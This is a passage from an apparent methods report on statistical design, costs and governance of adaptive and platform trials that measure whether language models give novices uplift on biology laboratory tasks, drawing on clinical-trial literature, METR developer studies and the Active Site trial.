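The combined statistic is (0.83 + 1.87)/√2 = 1.91, which is below 1.96. Bauer and Köhne's product is 0.0063, which is also not significant. The ordinary test would have shown significant uplift, but its threshold is no longer valid because the first result determined the size of the second stage.

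The drawback of this protection is that, with these weights, each first-stage participant has about 1.7 times as much influence on the result as each second-stage participant. A team that changed the weights after the first stage would lose control of alpha, even though it is reasonable to argue that the second group deserves more weight because it is larger and more recent.

### The conditional error principle

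Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer (2004) extended the idea to unplanned changes. Before making a change, the statistician calculates the conditional error, which is the probability that the original trial would end in a false positive, given the data so far. This is conditional power with an assumed effect of zero. The team may then redesign the rest of the trial however it likes, provided that the new part's probability of a false positive is no higher than the conditional error.

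In the worked example, the information fraction was 0.5 and the running total of evidence was 0.83 × √0.5 = 0.58. The conditional error was

1 − Φ( [1.96 − 0.58] / √0.5 ) ≈ 0.026

The second stage therefore needed a p-value of at most 0.026, but its p-value was 0.031. The two methods always agree in simple cases like this one, where the preset weights match the original plan.

A team could use the conditional error principle to redesign a trial disrupted by events outside its control, such as the sudden loss of laboratory space, but the principle controls only the false-positive rate. If the redesigned part tests a different model, a significant result doesn't show which of the two models helps. The FDA's draft covers only changes planned before the trial begins, so a regulator might also be less willing to accept an unplanned redesign.

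Choosing the sample size midway through a trial improves efficiency only slightly. Hampson and Jennison cite earlier work in which the best adaptive rules hardly improved on well-chosen group sequential designs, and they found the same for trials with delayed outcomes. An uplift team that can afford the larger sample would usually do just as well by planning for a modest effect from the start and stopping early if the effect turns out to be large.

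Resizing can also reveal the interim result. If the rule in the protocol is to triple the second stage's sample size when the difference is between 5 and 10 points, anyone who learns the new size knows roughly how the arms compare. The FDA's draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each covers a wide range of results, and keeping the exact rule in a confidential document.

### Enrichment

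Enrichment means enrolling more people from a subgroup that seems to respond more strongly. A trial might begin with all kinds of novices and, after an interim analysis, admit only those with some training in biology. The team has to name the candidate subgroup in advance, combine the results from each stage with a method such as a combination test, and correct for testing more than one population. The final estimate will still tend to be too high, as in trials that stop early for benefit.

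An interim analysis is often too small to identify reliably which subgroup has the larger uplift. Suppose the first stage has 38 people per arm, split evenly between two subgroups, and the true uplift is 20 points in one subgroup and 10 in the other. If about 30% of people succeed overall, the observed difference between the two uplifts has a standard error of about 21 points. The subgroup with the larger true uplift would then show the larger observed uplift only about two times in three.

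The Active Site trial offers no obvious candidate either. Hong and colleagues found no significant variation in the effect on cell culture by nonverbal reasoning, biology experience, or earlier use of LLMs or YouTube searches, but their tests had limited power, so differences may exist. For now, a team mainly worried about people with some training should recruit them from the first day, since that makes the estimand clear and avoids the selection problem.

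### Response-adaptive randomisation

Response-adaptive randomisation changes the assignment probabilities as outcomes arrive, so that new participants are more likely to join the arm that has done better. Its appeal in medicine is mainly ethical, because fewer patients receive the inferior treatment. That argument hardly applies to an uplift study, because participants in the control arm come to no harm.

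The method also needs quick outcomes. *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure* explains that each result should ideally be known before the next person enters, and that researchers have long cited delay as one of the main barriers to using the method. In a trial that enrols 10 people a week for an eight-week task, 80 of the 150 participants would have joined before the first result came in.

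*Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses* (2026) proposes an adaptive randomization procedure for trials in which people enrol in groups and outcomes may arrive late or never. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) argues that a related design keeps its large-sample properties when outcomes are delayed. Those properties may not apply to an uplift trial with only 75 people per arm, and no procedure can reassign people who have already finished.

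The most serious objection is that success rates can drift over time. Suppose that the model makes no difference, but later participants do better because the staff have improved the instructions. In the first cohort, 25 people join each arm and 20% of each arm succeed. The LLM arm happens to be ahead when the team sets the ratio for the second cohort, perhaps on an early milestone, so 40 people join it and only 10 join the control arm. In this cohort, 40% of each arm succeed. Across both cohorts, the LLM arm has 21 successes among 65 people (32%) and the control arm has 9 among 35 (26%). The trial shows an uplift of nearly 7 percentage points that comes entirely from the timing of enrolment. The FDA's draft calls this perhaps the most concerning problem with the method.

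Defenders can reply that the mistake lies in the analysis. Success rates are identical within each cohort, so comparing people only with others in their own cohort shows no uplift. The FDA's draft accepts a version of this reply, saying that a team can control alpha by changing the ratio only once or a few times and combining the stages with preset weights. Another remedy is a re-randomisation test, in which a computer repeats the assignment procedure many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

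These remedies deal with the false positives, but unequal arms still reduce precision. With a ratio of four to one, the second cohort would need 78 people to estimate uplift as precisely as 50 people in equal arms. The imbalance would also give participants and staff reason to suspect that the model was ahead. A two-arm uplift trial gains nothing from unequal arms, so it should keep them equal.

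## Adding the successor model to a running trial

Dividing a trial into cohorts lets the team bring in a new model between cohorts. Suppose a team has places for 150 people, in three successive cohorts of 50, and the developer releases a successor just as the first cohort finishes. The team has results from 25 people who used the old snapshot and 25 controls, and 100 places left. It can finish with the old snapshot, switch all later LLM participants to the successor, open a new arm for the successor while the old arm continues, or abandon the trial and restart.

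The table shows how each choice would affect each comparison. The power figures assume a one-sided alpha of 5% and Active Site's planned success rates for both models.

| Response | Old model v. controls | Successor v. controls | Power, old model | Power, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish with the old snapshot | 75 v. 75 | None | 90% | None |
| Switch everyone | 25 v. 25 | 50 v. 50 | 51% | 77% |
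| Open a new arm, with later places split equally | 58 v. 58 | 33 v. 33 | 83% | 62% |
| Restart with the successor | Discarded | 50 v. 50 | None | 77% |

A team that replaces the old model with its successor between cohorts can still estimate each model's effect, because each cohort has its own controls. Replacing the model in the middle of a cohort, as the Active Site trial did, would prevent this.

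Restarting gives the successor the same 50 v. 50 comparison as switching, but it discards the first cohort. It makes sense mainly when that cohort has exposed a fault in the design, such as an outcome that almost nobody reaches, because a new arm would have the same fault. A restart can also be slow. The first Active Site trial needed four people's full attention for over a year, according to METR (2026), though a repeat with the same tasks should take less.

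Finishing the trial with the old snapshot is the right choice if the important decision still concerns that snapshot, for instance because the developer has published its weights. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* suggests making such choices formally, by computing the value of adapting a trial to include a new treatment. For misuse studies, this would require a numerical estimate of how bad a wrong decision about safeguards would be, and few people would agree on one. But a team can at least write down which decisions each result could still change.

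### Tracker trials and CEEBIT

Surgeons had to make similar choices decades ago. In 1991, a surgical team showed that doctors could repair an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, with a fabric tube held in place by an expandable stent. Several competing devices followed, and their designs changed almost monthly. *Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) explains that if researchers start a randomised trial too early in such a period, its result may seem irrelevant by the time it arrives, but if they wait too long, doctors may already have made up their minds and the chance to collect good data may be permanently lost.

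Lilford and colleagues argue for starting trials early, though many researchers would wait for the technology to settle. They propose "tracker" trials, which follow the technology as it develops and inform its development. Schroeder (2008), in *Evidence-based medicine in rapidly changing technologies*, adds that such trials have flexible protocols, no fixed sample size and repeated interim analyses. He also gives the argument for waiting, that surgeons need time to learn a new procedure before a trial of it can be fair. Uplift investigators have less reason to wait, because they want to know what inexperienced people can do with a model now.

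A negative result from an older version is easy to dismiss. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* gives the example of SAMMPRIS, a stent trial with disappointing results. Some people explained the results by pointing to advances in stents and surgical technique since the trial began. They may be right, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no arm with the newer devices. People already raise the same objection to uplift studies that find little effect.

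Mohr and colleagues proposed CEEBIT, a framework for continuously evaluating health apps and websites, in *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013), two years before they argued for testing principles. A clinic or app marketplace would offer several tools, or several versions of one tool, and routinely collect their users' outcomes. It would remove tools with worse outcomes and could add new ones at any time. The framework includes criteria for judging a tool inferior and methods of assigning users to tools.

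CEEBIT suits an organisation that wants to find the best tool for its patients, which it can do by comparing tools with one another. An uplift study has a different purpose and needs people working without AI. CEEBIT is also closer to a proposal than an established method. Anis, Benzies and colleagues (2025) reviewed newer alternatives to conventional trials in *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* and recommended only one, called IDEAS. They judged the others insufficiently developed and somewhat weaker in internal validity. Their review concerned children's health programmes, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

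*Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* points out that CEEBIT can't work if ethics boards require researchers to lock the product when participants give consent. An uplift team that may add a successor could face the same problem, so before the trial starts it should ask its ethics board to approve a class of models and a procedure for adding them.

### Platform trials

Platform trials apply the same idea with the statistical rigor of a drug trial. They run indefinitely under one master protocol. Treatments enter and leave, and all share a control arm. *Precision Medicine and the Institutional Review Board* notes that researchers do the laborious start-up work only once. Its example is NCI-MATCH, a cancer trial made up of many smaller studies, each for a particular genetic mutation.

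*The RADx Tech Clinical Studies Core* describes a platform for testing new devices that detect the virus that causes COVID-19, a fast-moving technology. The devices were ready at different times, so the investigators added each one when it became available. A device left once its study had enrolled enough people, or earlier if an interim analysis was unfavourable. The investigators used a shared protocol, consent form and set of templates so that they didn't have to design each study from scratch.

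RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, is among the best-known platform trials. It enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and assigned twice as many people to usual care as to each drug. In the comparison of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with usual care, 22.9% of 2,104 treated patients died within 28 days, against 25.7% of 4,321 patients on usual care. After adjusting for age, the death rate was 17% lower with dexamethasone (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). The investigators announced the result in June, about three months after the trial began.

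Many of the same usual-care patients also served as controls for hydroxychloroquine, which did not help. Of the 1,561 patients treated with it, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 controls. RECOVERY was fast because thousands of patients were available and the main outcome was known after only 28 days. An uplift platform with 150 places and an eight-week task could use the same structure, but it would be slower.

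### How many controls to share

If two models enter a trial together, the team can compare both with the whole control arm. With 150 people split equally among the three arms, it compares 50 people using each model with the same 50 controls. In two separate trials of 75 people each, it would compare about 37 people with 37 controls. Sharing the control arm lowers the variance of each estimated uplift by 25%.

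The team can gain slightly more by enlarging the control arm, since every comparison uses it. Suppose k models have n people each and the control arm has cn, so the total is N = n(k + c). The variance of each comparison is proportional to

1/n + 1/(cn) = (k + 1 + c + k/c) / N

This is smallest when c = √k, so the rule is to have √k controls for each person on a given model. For four drugs, the rule gives RECOVERY's ratio of two to one. For two models and 150 people, it gives 62 controls and 44 people per model. That split lowers the variance by only another 3% compared with equal arms, so a small team loses little by keeping the arms equal.

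The rule assumes that all the models are available from the start. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where a second treatment arrives late. It derives the allocation that makes the less precise of the two treatment estimates as precise as possible. While only one treatment is available, half of the participants should be controls. If the second treatment arrives when half or more of the total sample has already enrolled, the best plan is to run two consecutive trials, closing the first treatment arm and splitting the remaining places between the second treatment and the control arm. If it arrives earlier, both treatment arms should stay open until the end, but most of the treated participants should receive the second treatment.

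In the example, the successor arrives after one-third of the sample has been enrolled. By this criterion, the remaining 100 people should be split into about 45 controls, 43 using the successor and 12 using the old model. Power would be roughly 72% for each model. The √k rule would instead assign 29 people to each model, giving 83% power for the old one and 62% for the successor.

Bofill Roig and colleagues wanted equal precision partly because several drug companies may share a platform and each deserves the same chance of success. An uplift team may reasonably care more about the successor. If it stopped assigning people to the old model, the power to detect the successor's effect would rise from 72% to 77%, but the power to detect the old model's effect would fall from 72% to 51%. Reserving a dozen places for the old model seems worthwhile unless the developer is about to withdraw it or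 no one needs to know its effect anymore.

### False positives across several models

A team that tests two models has two chances of a false positive. It can set alpha at 2.5% for each comparison, or it can limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across both comparisons, to 2.5%.

If neither model helps and the two comparisons have separate control arms, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%. With a fully shared control arm of the same size as the others, it is slightly lower, about 4.5%, because the two errors tend to occur together. Sharing the control arm also raises the chance of falsely declaring uplift for both models from about 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 220. If the shared control arm happens to perform unusually poorly, every model compared with it looks helpful, so two positive results from one platform are not fully independent.

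The team could hold the family-wise error rate at 2.5% by testing each model at 1.25%, which requires a z-statistic of 2.24. A method that accounts for the shared controls lowers this threshold to 2.21. Either threshold reduces power, and a platform trial with no planned end has no fixed number of models to correct for.

Separate thresholds are easier to defend when each result informs a decision about one named model. Nobody would correct for the second model if another team had tested it in a separate trial. In misuse research, a stricter threshold also increases the risk of missing real uplift. A correction is necessary if the team intends to announce that "AI provides uplift" whenever any model shows a positive result. After testing 20 models that provide no uplift, each with its own controls, the chance of at least one such announcement would be about 40%. Either way, the team should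 publish the number of models tested alongside any positive result.

### When to drop an arm

CEEBIT removes the tools that work worst, and a drug platform removes drugs that are unlikely to help. An uplift team that did the same would risk the false reassurance of an early futility stop. It should keep the arm open until it has answered the question or the question no longer matters. An arm could close when:

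- its result crosses the stopping boundary for uplift;
- its confidence interval falls below the level of concern;
- it reaches its maximum size;
- the developer withdraws the snapshot and no open decision depends on it.

The freed places can go to the other arms from the next cohort on. The team should then compare people only with others from the same period and combine the results across periods afterwards, as with response-adaptive randomisation.

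The trial also needs a rule for opening a new arm. A successor model's release is a sound trigger, as long as nobody who has seen the results by arm can influence the release date.

### Controls enrolled before the new arm opened

Once a successor joins the trial, controls randomised during the same period as its users are called concurrent controls, and those randomised earlier are non-concurrent. Including the non-concurrent controls makes the control arm larger, which is tempting in a small trial.

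Suppose each arm has 50 people in each period, and the control arm's success rate rises from 10% to 20% because the staff improved the instructions. The old model adds 10 percentage points in both periods. The successor has stricter safeguards and adds nothing.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Old model | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
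| Successor | Not yet available | 10 of 50 (20%) |

A comparison with concurrent controls correctly shows no uplift from the successor. If the team pools all the controls, 15 of 100 succeeded, and the successor appears to give 5 points of uplift. With these success rates and a nominal alpha of 2.5%, the pooled test would give a false positive in about one trial in eight. If the control arm's success rate had fallen between periods, pooling would have hidden real uplift.

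RECOVERY's controls changed in this way because of the trial's own success. In its later test of the drug tocilizumab, 82% of patients were taking a corticosteroid such as dexamethasone. An analysis that compared the tocilizumab patients with usual-care patients from spring 2020 would have counted some of the steroid's benefit as tocilizumab's.

### What period adjustment assumes

Statisticians can use the old model's arm to correct for the change. It ran in both periods, so its own improvement indicates how much conditions changed. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, show that a regression with a separate term for each period estimates the control arm's result in period 2 as

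(1 − ϱ) × C₂ + ϱ × [C₁ + (M₂ − M₁)]

C₁ and C₂ are the control arm's average results in the two periods, and M₁ and M₂ are the old model's. The part in square brackets is the earlier controls' result plus the change in the old model's arm. The weight ϱ depends on the group sizes and is 0.25 when all four groups are the same size. In the example, the bracketed part is 10 + (30 − 20) = 20%, which matches the later controls' result, so the false uplift disappears.

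The benefit is modest. When ϱ is 0.25, the variance of the control estimate falls by 25% and the variance of the successor's estimated uplift falls by 12.5%, which is equivalent to adding about 14% more people to both arms. In the smaller trial with 12 later participants on the old model, ϱ is about 0.12 and the variance of the uplift estimate falls by about 6%. If the old arm closes when the successor arrives, nothing links the two periods, so ϱ is zero and the earlier controls add no information to this estimate.

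The correction works only if the change over time is the same in every arm, which is doubtful in an uplift study. Suppose search engines start giving better AI-generated answers, which help people without a chatbot but add little for those with one. The control arm's success rate might rise from 10% to 20% while the old model's arm stayed at 20%. The correction would then leave the earlier controls at 10 + (20 − 20) = 10%, the combined control estimate would be 17.5%, and a successor that provided no uplift would appear to add 2.5 points.

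The change must also be equal on the regression's scale, which for yes-or-no outcomes is usually the logarithm of the odds. An increase from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds of success by 2.25. The same multiplication would take the old model's arm from 20% to 36%, but in the table it rises only to 30%. A logistic regression would therefore correct the earlier controls to about 16%, and its combined estimate for period 2 would be about 19%. The error is only one point, but Bofill Roig and colleagues found that violating either assumption can raise the false-positive rate. If both assumptions hold, the method controls that rate even when conditions drift gradually instead of changing in one step.

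Other methods have the same problem. *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, König and colleagues, 2022) examines a Bayesian "time machine" and a method based on network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. Both use data from all the arms to estimate the change over time. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) also covers Bayesian methods that give earlier controls less weight when they differ more from later ones. In a cohort of 25 controls, however, even a 10-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka and colleagues, 2025) proposes further ways to model time, for trials with enough data to support them.

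An uplift trial should base its main result on concurrent controls and report the adjusted analysis, which includes earlier controls, as secondary. The possible gain from earlier controls is small, and outcomes are most likely to change over time because AI in everyday tools improves, which affects the arms differently.

### Recruiting people to work without AI

A platform trial needs new controls for as long as it runs, and METR's experience with software developers suggests that controls may become harder to find. In METR's first study, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result.

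METR (2026) describes the second experiment, which had 57 developers, ten from the first study and 47 new ones, and over 800 tasks across 143 software projects. Developers proposed tasks from their own work, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

Among the ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). Among the new recruits, they took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that AI now sped up the returning developers, whom it had previously slowed down, and made little difference to the new recruits.

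METR decided it couldn't rely on these estimates. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Developers tended to withhold the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If AI halves the time for 30 tasks out of 100 and saves 10% on the other 70, the average saving is 22%. If developers withhold 20 of those 30 tasks, the average saving on the remaining 80 is 15%. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because the withheld tasks never enter the experiment.

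Other problems appeared after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some reported differences in the quality of their work between the two conditions. People who let an AI agent work on one task while they did another found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The lower pay probably also discouraged people from taking part, so attachment to AI wasn't the only reason recruitment was difficult.

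A laboratory uplift study has two advantages. Investigators set the tasks, so participants can't withhold the ones best suited to AI, and the volunteers are novices who don't already do this work with a chatbot. But it usually keeps each person in one condition throughout, and METR warns that doing this with developers would worsen the selection of participants. A volunteer who dislikes working without AI for an afternoon may refuse to enroll if it could mean eight weeks without AI, or may drop out after being assigned to the control arm.

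If the keenest AI users don't enroll, the trial may underestimate what they could do with a model. If they enroll but drop out only from the control arm, the two arms no longer contain similar people, and the direction of the bias depends on who leaves. Comparisons with earlier controls also become less reliable, because the people willing to work without AI may differ from year to year.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and a return to fixed tasks. The first two could also help uplift teams. A platform with two model arms and a control arm, all of equal size, gives volunteers a two-in-three chance of using AI, which may make recruitment easier. In every cohort, the team should record how many people decline because of the control condition and how many leave each arm. If controls become impossible to recruit, the old model could serve as the comparison.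 The trial would then show whether the successor helps more than its predecessor, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

### Testing newer models on old conversations

Researchers can also learn something about a successor without recruiting anyone. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND re-examined the Active Site trial in November 2026 using participants' conversations with the models, laboratory notebooks and other records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on molecular cloning. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

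Of the 77 people in the LLM arm, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Yet only 12 completed the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many participants had requested incorrect materials along with the correct ones. They checked the notebooks and found that only 33 people had used the right materials in their final attempt, and 29 of those had also used the right method.

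The 12 successes therefore came from 29 people who could have succeeded, not 56, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% instead of the 21% that the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond much better to poorly written questions. *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the mid-2025 models gave less help than a current text-based source could have.

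Better advice might have raised the LLM arm's success rate from 16% to about 32%. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials chose correctly and that 41% of them then succeeded, which gives about 25 of the 77. The control arm's rate was 18%, and a 14-point advantage over it would have been large enough to matter.

But the 41% success rate comes from the 29 people who had already chosen the right materials and method, and they may also have been more careful at the bench. The others might have failed there even with perfect advice. Seventeen of the 29 still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill, or of advice about it, remained a serious obstacle. A newer model might also help with the bench work, though, which would raise the rate. The calculation covers only one of the three core tasks, so it is weak evidence about the primary outcome.

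*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what a safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. Putting an old question to a new model measures the quality of its answer, but not whether a novice would have believed, understood or carried out that answer. The rest of the conversation would also have changed, because people's later questions depended on the old model's replies and on mistakes that a better model might have prevented. A 2026 control arm would also have better search tools than a 2025 one.

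The weight to give the new results depends partly on how important hands-on skill is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on novices' inexperience. If the paper is right, correct written advice would remove more of the difficulty than many people assume. Jia and colleagues and Rodriguez's team both write for SecureBio, so their opinions are not independent, but the recount from the notebooks doesn't depend on accepting the wider argument.

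A platform team could use old conversations to decide which successor models to add as arms. The team would save the questions where earlier participants went wrong and put them to each new model when it comes out. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The team should add a successor to the next cohort, alongside new controls, if it corrects most of its predecessor's mistakes, and could hold off if it repeats them.

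## Cost, staffing and time

Interim looks, extra cohorts and new arms all add work, which a team has to budget for before it knows how long the trial will run. Few people have measured how much work they add, and nearly all the evidence comes from medicine.

### What adaptive trials cost in medicine

The most detailed figures come from the Costing Adaptive Trials project. In *Costs and staffing resource requirements for adaptive clinical trials*, Wilson, Biggs and colleagues (2021) asked UK clinical trials units, the specialist teams that run many academic trials, to budget for five hypothetical trials under both a fixed and an adaptive design. The trials were closely modelled on real ones. Of the 53 units invited, seven returned at least one pair of budgets, and each trial received five or six pairs. The table gives the median increase for the adaptive version, with the full range for total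 staff time.

| Adaptation | Total staff time | Statistics | Data management | Trial management | Non-staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look, stopping for futility | 3.9% (2.7–27.7%) | 9.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Changing the doses after one look | 2.2% (0.7–17.5%) | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Several arms, dropping the weak ones | 3.0% (1.3–7.9%) | 16.7% | 9.6% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Two patient groups, each with early stopping | 3.0% (1.0–34.2%) | 11.1% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
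| Sample-size re-estimation | 26.5% (0.8–38.9%) | 36.8% | 28.8% | 22.2% | 13.5% |

Re-estimation looks expensive because the units budgeted for the longest trial the rule allowed. One interviewee said they had to assume that "the more costly and longer option is what will be selected". Most of the 26.5% is therefore for extra trial months that may never happen.

Most of the other additional resources are for statisticians. One interviewee allowed two extra weeks for the design, two for the analysis plan and four for the interim analysis. Some units also budgeted for a second statistician, so that one could see the results by arm while the other stayed blinded. Data managers also need time to check the data before each look and to change the randomisation software if an arm closes.

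The Active Site trial, for example, took at least four person-years of work. Adding 3.9% to that would take one person about eight weeks, while adding 27.7% would take more than a year. Units with more experience of adaptive designs generally added less, so a team running its first adaptive uplift study should probably budget towards the upper end of this range.

These figures are forecasts from people who did not have to run the trials. Units that had never run an adaptive trial also seemed less likely to take part, and their estimates might have been higher. In *Practical guidance for planning resources required to support publicly-funded adaptive clinical trials*, Wason, Dimairo and colleagues (2022) say they know of only one comparison of actual costs. It found no significant difference between adaptive and non-adaptive trials, but such comparisons are unreliable because adaptive designs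 may be more common in some diseases and phases of research than in others.

### What carries over to uplift studies

An uplift team would need to do the same statistical work. Before the trial, it has to simulate the design under various success rates, which takes longer for an unusual design than for a standard group sequential one.

An interim look also needs fast grading, which can conflict with blinding. In the Active Site trial, staff mixed samples from both arms and assessed them in batches, so that nobody could guess the arm from the timing. A team using this method has to finish a whole batch before the interim look, which may require more assessors or equipment. Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before unblinding, and a team that did the same could run an interim analysis in days instead of the interviewee's four weeks.

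An adaptive trial can need ethics review more than once. An outside review board approved Active Site's protocol and every amendment to it. Each review takes time, but a trial can avoid repeat reviews if the board approves the possible changes at the start.

Other costs have no counterpart in the medical budgets:

- **Hosting a snapshot.** Somebody has to keep the old model running after most customers have moved on.
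- **Access without safeguards.** Switching off the safety classifiers, as in the Active Site trial, takes an agreement with each developer, restricted devices and logs of what participants do.
- **Security clearance.** If the tasks or results are classified, the statisticians, assessors and monitoring committee may all need clearance. This shrinks the pool of people a team can hire at short notice.

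No public budget gives the cost of these items. The hosting cost probably depends on the model's size and falls on the developer. Clearance is likely to take more time than money.

### The size of a laboratory trial

Active Site scheduled 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions each, or 23,868 participant-hours. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $80 per scheduled hour. Participants' pay alone would have come to $1.2 million at the $50 an hour that METR recently paid software developers, so the choice of population greatly affects the cost.

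METR compares the total with the estimated costs of two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It argues that much of a benchmark's value lies in showing that models are still worse than experts, and models now pass most benchmarks within months. This weakens the case that benchmarks are much better value because researchers can rerun them on each new model. METR considers a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, a greater obstacle than a lack of money.

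### One batch or three cohorts

Early stopping can save participants' pay, materials, laboratory rent and supervisors' wages, but it can't recover what the team has already spent on design, piloting, equipment, ethics review and model access. Wason and colleagues point out that after stopping a trial, researchers still have to follow up the people already enrolled, close the sites, analyse the data and publish.

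METR says most of the costs of such a trial are fixed but gives no breakdown. The table below therefore uses invented figures that add up to Active Site's total. Fixed costs are $990,000 and each participant costs $5,000. The laboratory costs $20,000 a week for a batch of 150 people, or $12,000 a week for cohorts of 50. Interim analyses and a monitoring committee add $40,000 to the cost of the trial with cohorts.

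| | One batch | Three cohorts, completed | Stopped after two cohorts | Stopped after one cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Participants | $750,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Laboratory | $160,000 | $288,000 | $192,000 | $96,000 |
| Interim analyses | None | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $1,900,000 | $2,068,000 | $1,722,000 | $1,376,000 |
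| Weeks in the laboratory | 8 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

Stopping after one cohort uses a third of the participants but saves only a third of the money, and it is unlikely. If the planned effect is real, the worked design with O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries and 75 people per arm has a 2% chance of stopping at the first look and a 42% chance of stopping at the second. The average cost is then about $1.91 million, almost exactly the cost of running the trial in one batch, and the laboratory work takes 20 weeks on average instead of eight. With different assumptions, either design could cost less, but the sequential design would still take longer.

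A team whose laboratory can't hold all participants at once can still study them in one batch by running several sessions a day. Active Site ran a morning and an afternoon session, so it needed places for only about 77 people at once. A laboratory with 50 places could take 150 people in eight weeks by adding an evening session. The team would need more supervisors and enough equipment to store everyone's samples, but this would probably cost less than keeping the laboratory open for another 16 weeks.

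If cohorts are unavoidable, one interim look may be enough. Wason and colleagues describe Graves-PCD, a trial of up to 30 patients that tests four doses of a drug for thyroid disease. Its planners chose a single look after 15 patients because more looks would have added cost but little benefit.

The funder has to set aside money for the maximum sample size, even though the average sample size is lower. According to Wason and colleagues, most UK public funders ask for one figure, and some funding agreements cut off the money when a trial stops early, which penalises a team for finding the answer quickly. They recommend letting teams spend the savings on follow-up research. For an uplift study, the obvious follow-up is a trial of the successor model.

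### Planning time and the Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot uplift study run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Four of the five with o1 and three of the five without it finished within two attempts. Experts helped people who were stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what novices could do alone.

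Even this study needed a formal human-subjects review, safety training, a technician to test the task beforehand and observers who watched participants at all times. The team also changed the treatment while developing the study, switching to o1 after finding that a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice distracted volunteers. The Los Alamos paper is dated December 2025, but participants in the Active Site trial were already using o3, a later OpenAI model, by June 2025.

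According to the paper, designing, reviewing, running and interpreting such a study could take "weeks to months", so researchers can't do this for every model release. That estimate seems low for a full trial, since Active Site's team needed more than a year. The Los Alamos task was also too easy, so it didn't separate the arms well. The paper predicts that finding a realistic task that is hard enough would take an immense investment in testing candidate tasks on volunteers.

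Much of this planning doesn't depend on the model, so a team can choose and test the tasks, obtain ethics approval and write the analysis code before it picks a snapshot. If it picks the snapshot in the week before the first session, even a year of planning doesn't shorten the model's useful life. The team can also skip most of the planning for a second trial with the same tasks, so an organisation that runs trials regularly has a large advantage over one that starts afresh each time.

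### Who may see interim results

In most medical trials with interim analyses, a statistician with no other role in the trial compares the arms and sends a confidential report to the independent monitoring committee. The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the investigators learn only the recommendation. If they knew the treatment was ahead, they might recruit different people, encourage one arm more than the other or find reasons to change the outcome measure.

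Active Site already had much of this structure. An independent statistician randomised the participants, and only two coordinators knew who was in which arm. The coordinators collected the samples but took no part in designing the study, assessing outcomes or analysing data. A similar team could ask the independent statistician, who already has the allocation list, to prepare the interim comparison.

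It would also need a committee with no ties to the funders. Active Site had a ten-member advisory board that advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders had one representative each on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models. Staff from those developers also helped with design and operations. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. They report no interim comparison, so the board had no early results to leak. But if a board like this one also monitored interim results, an industry representative would see them.

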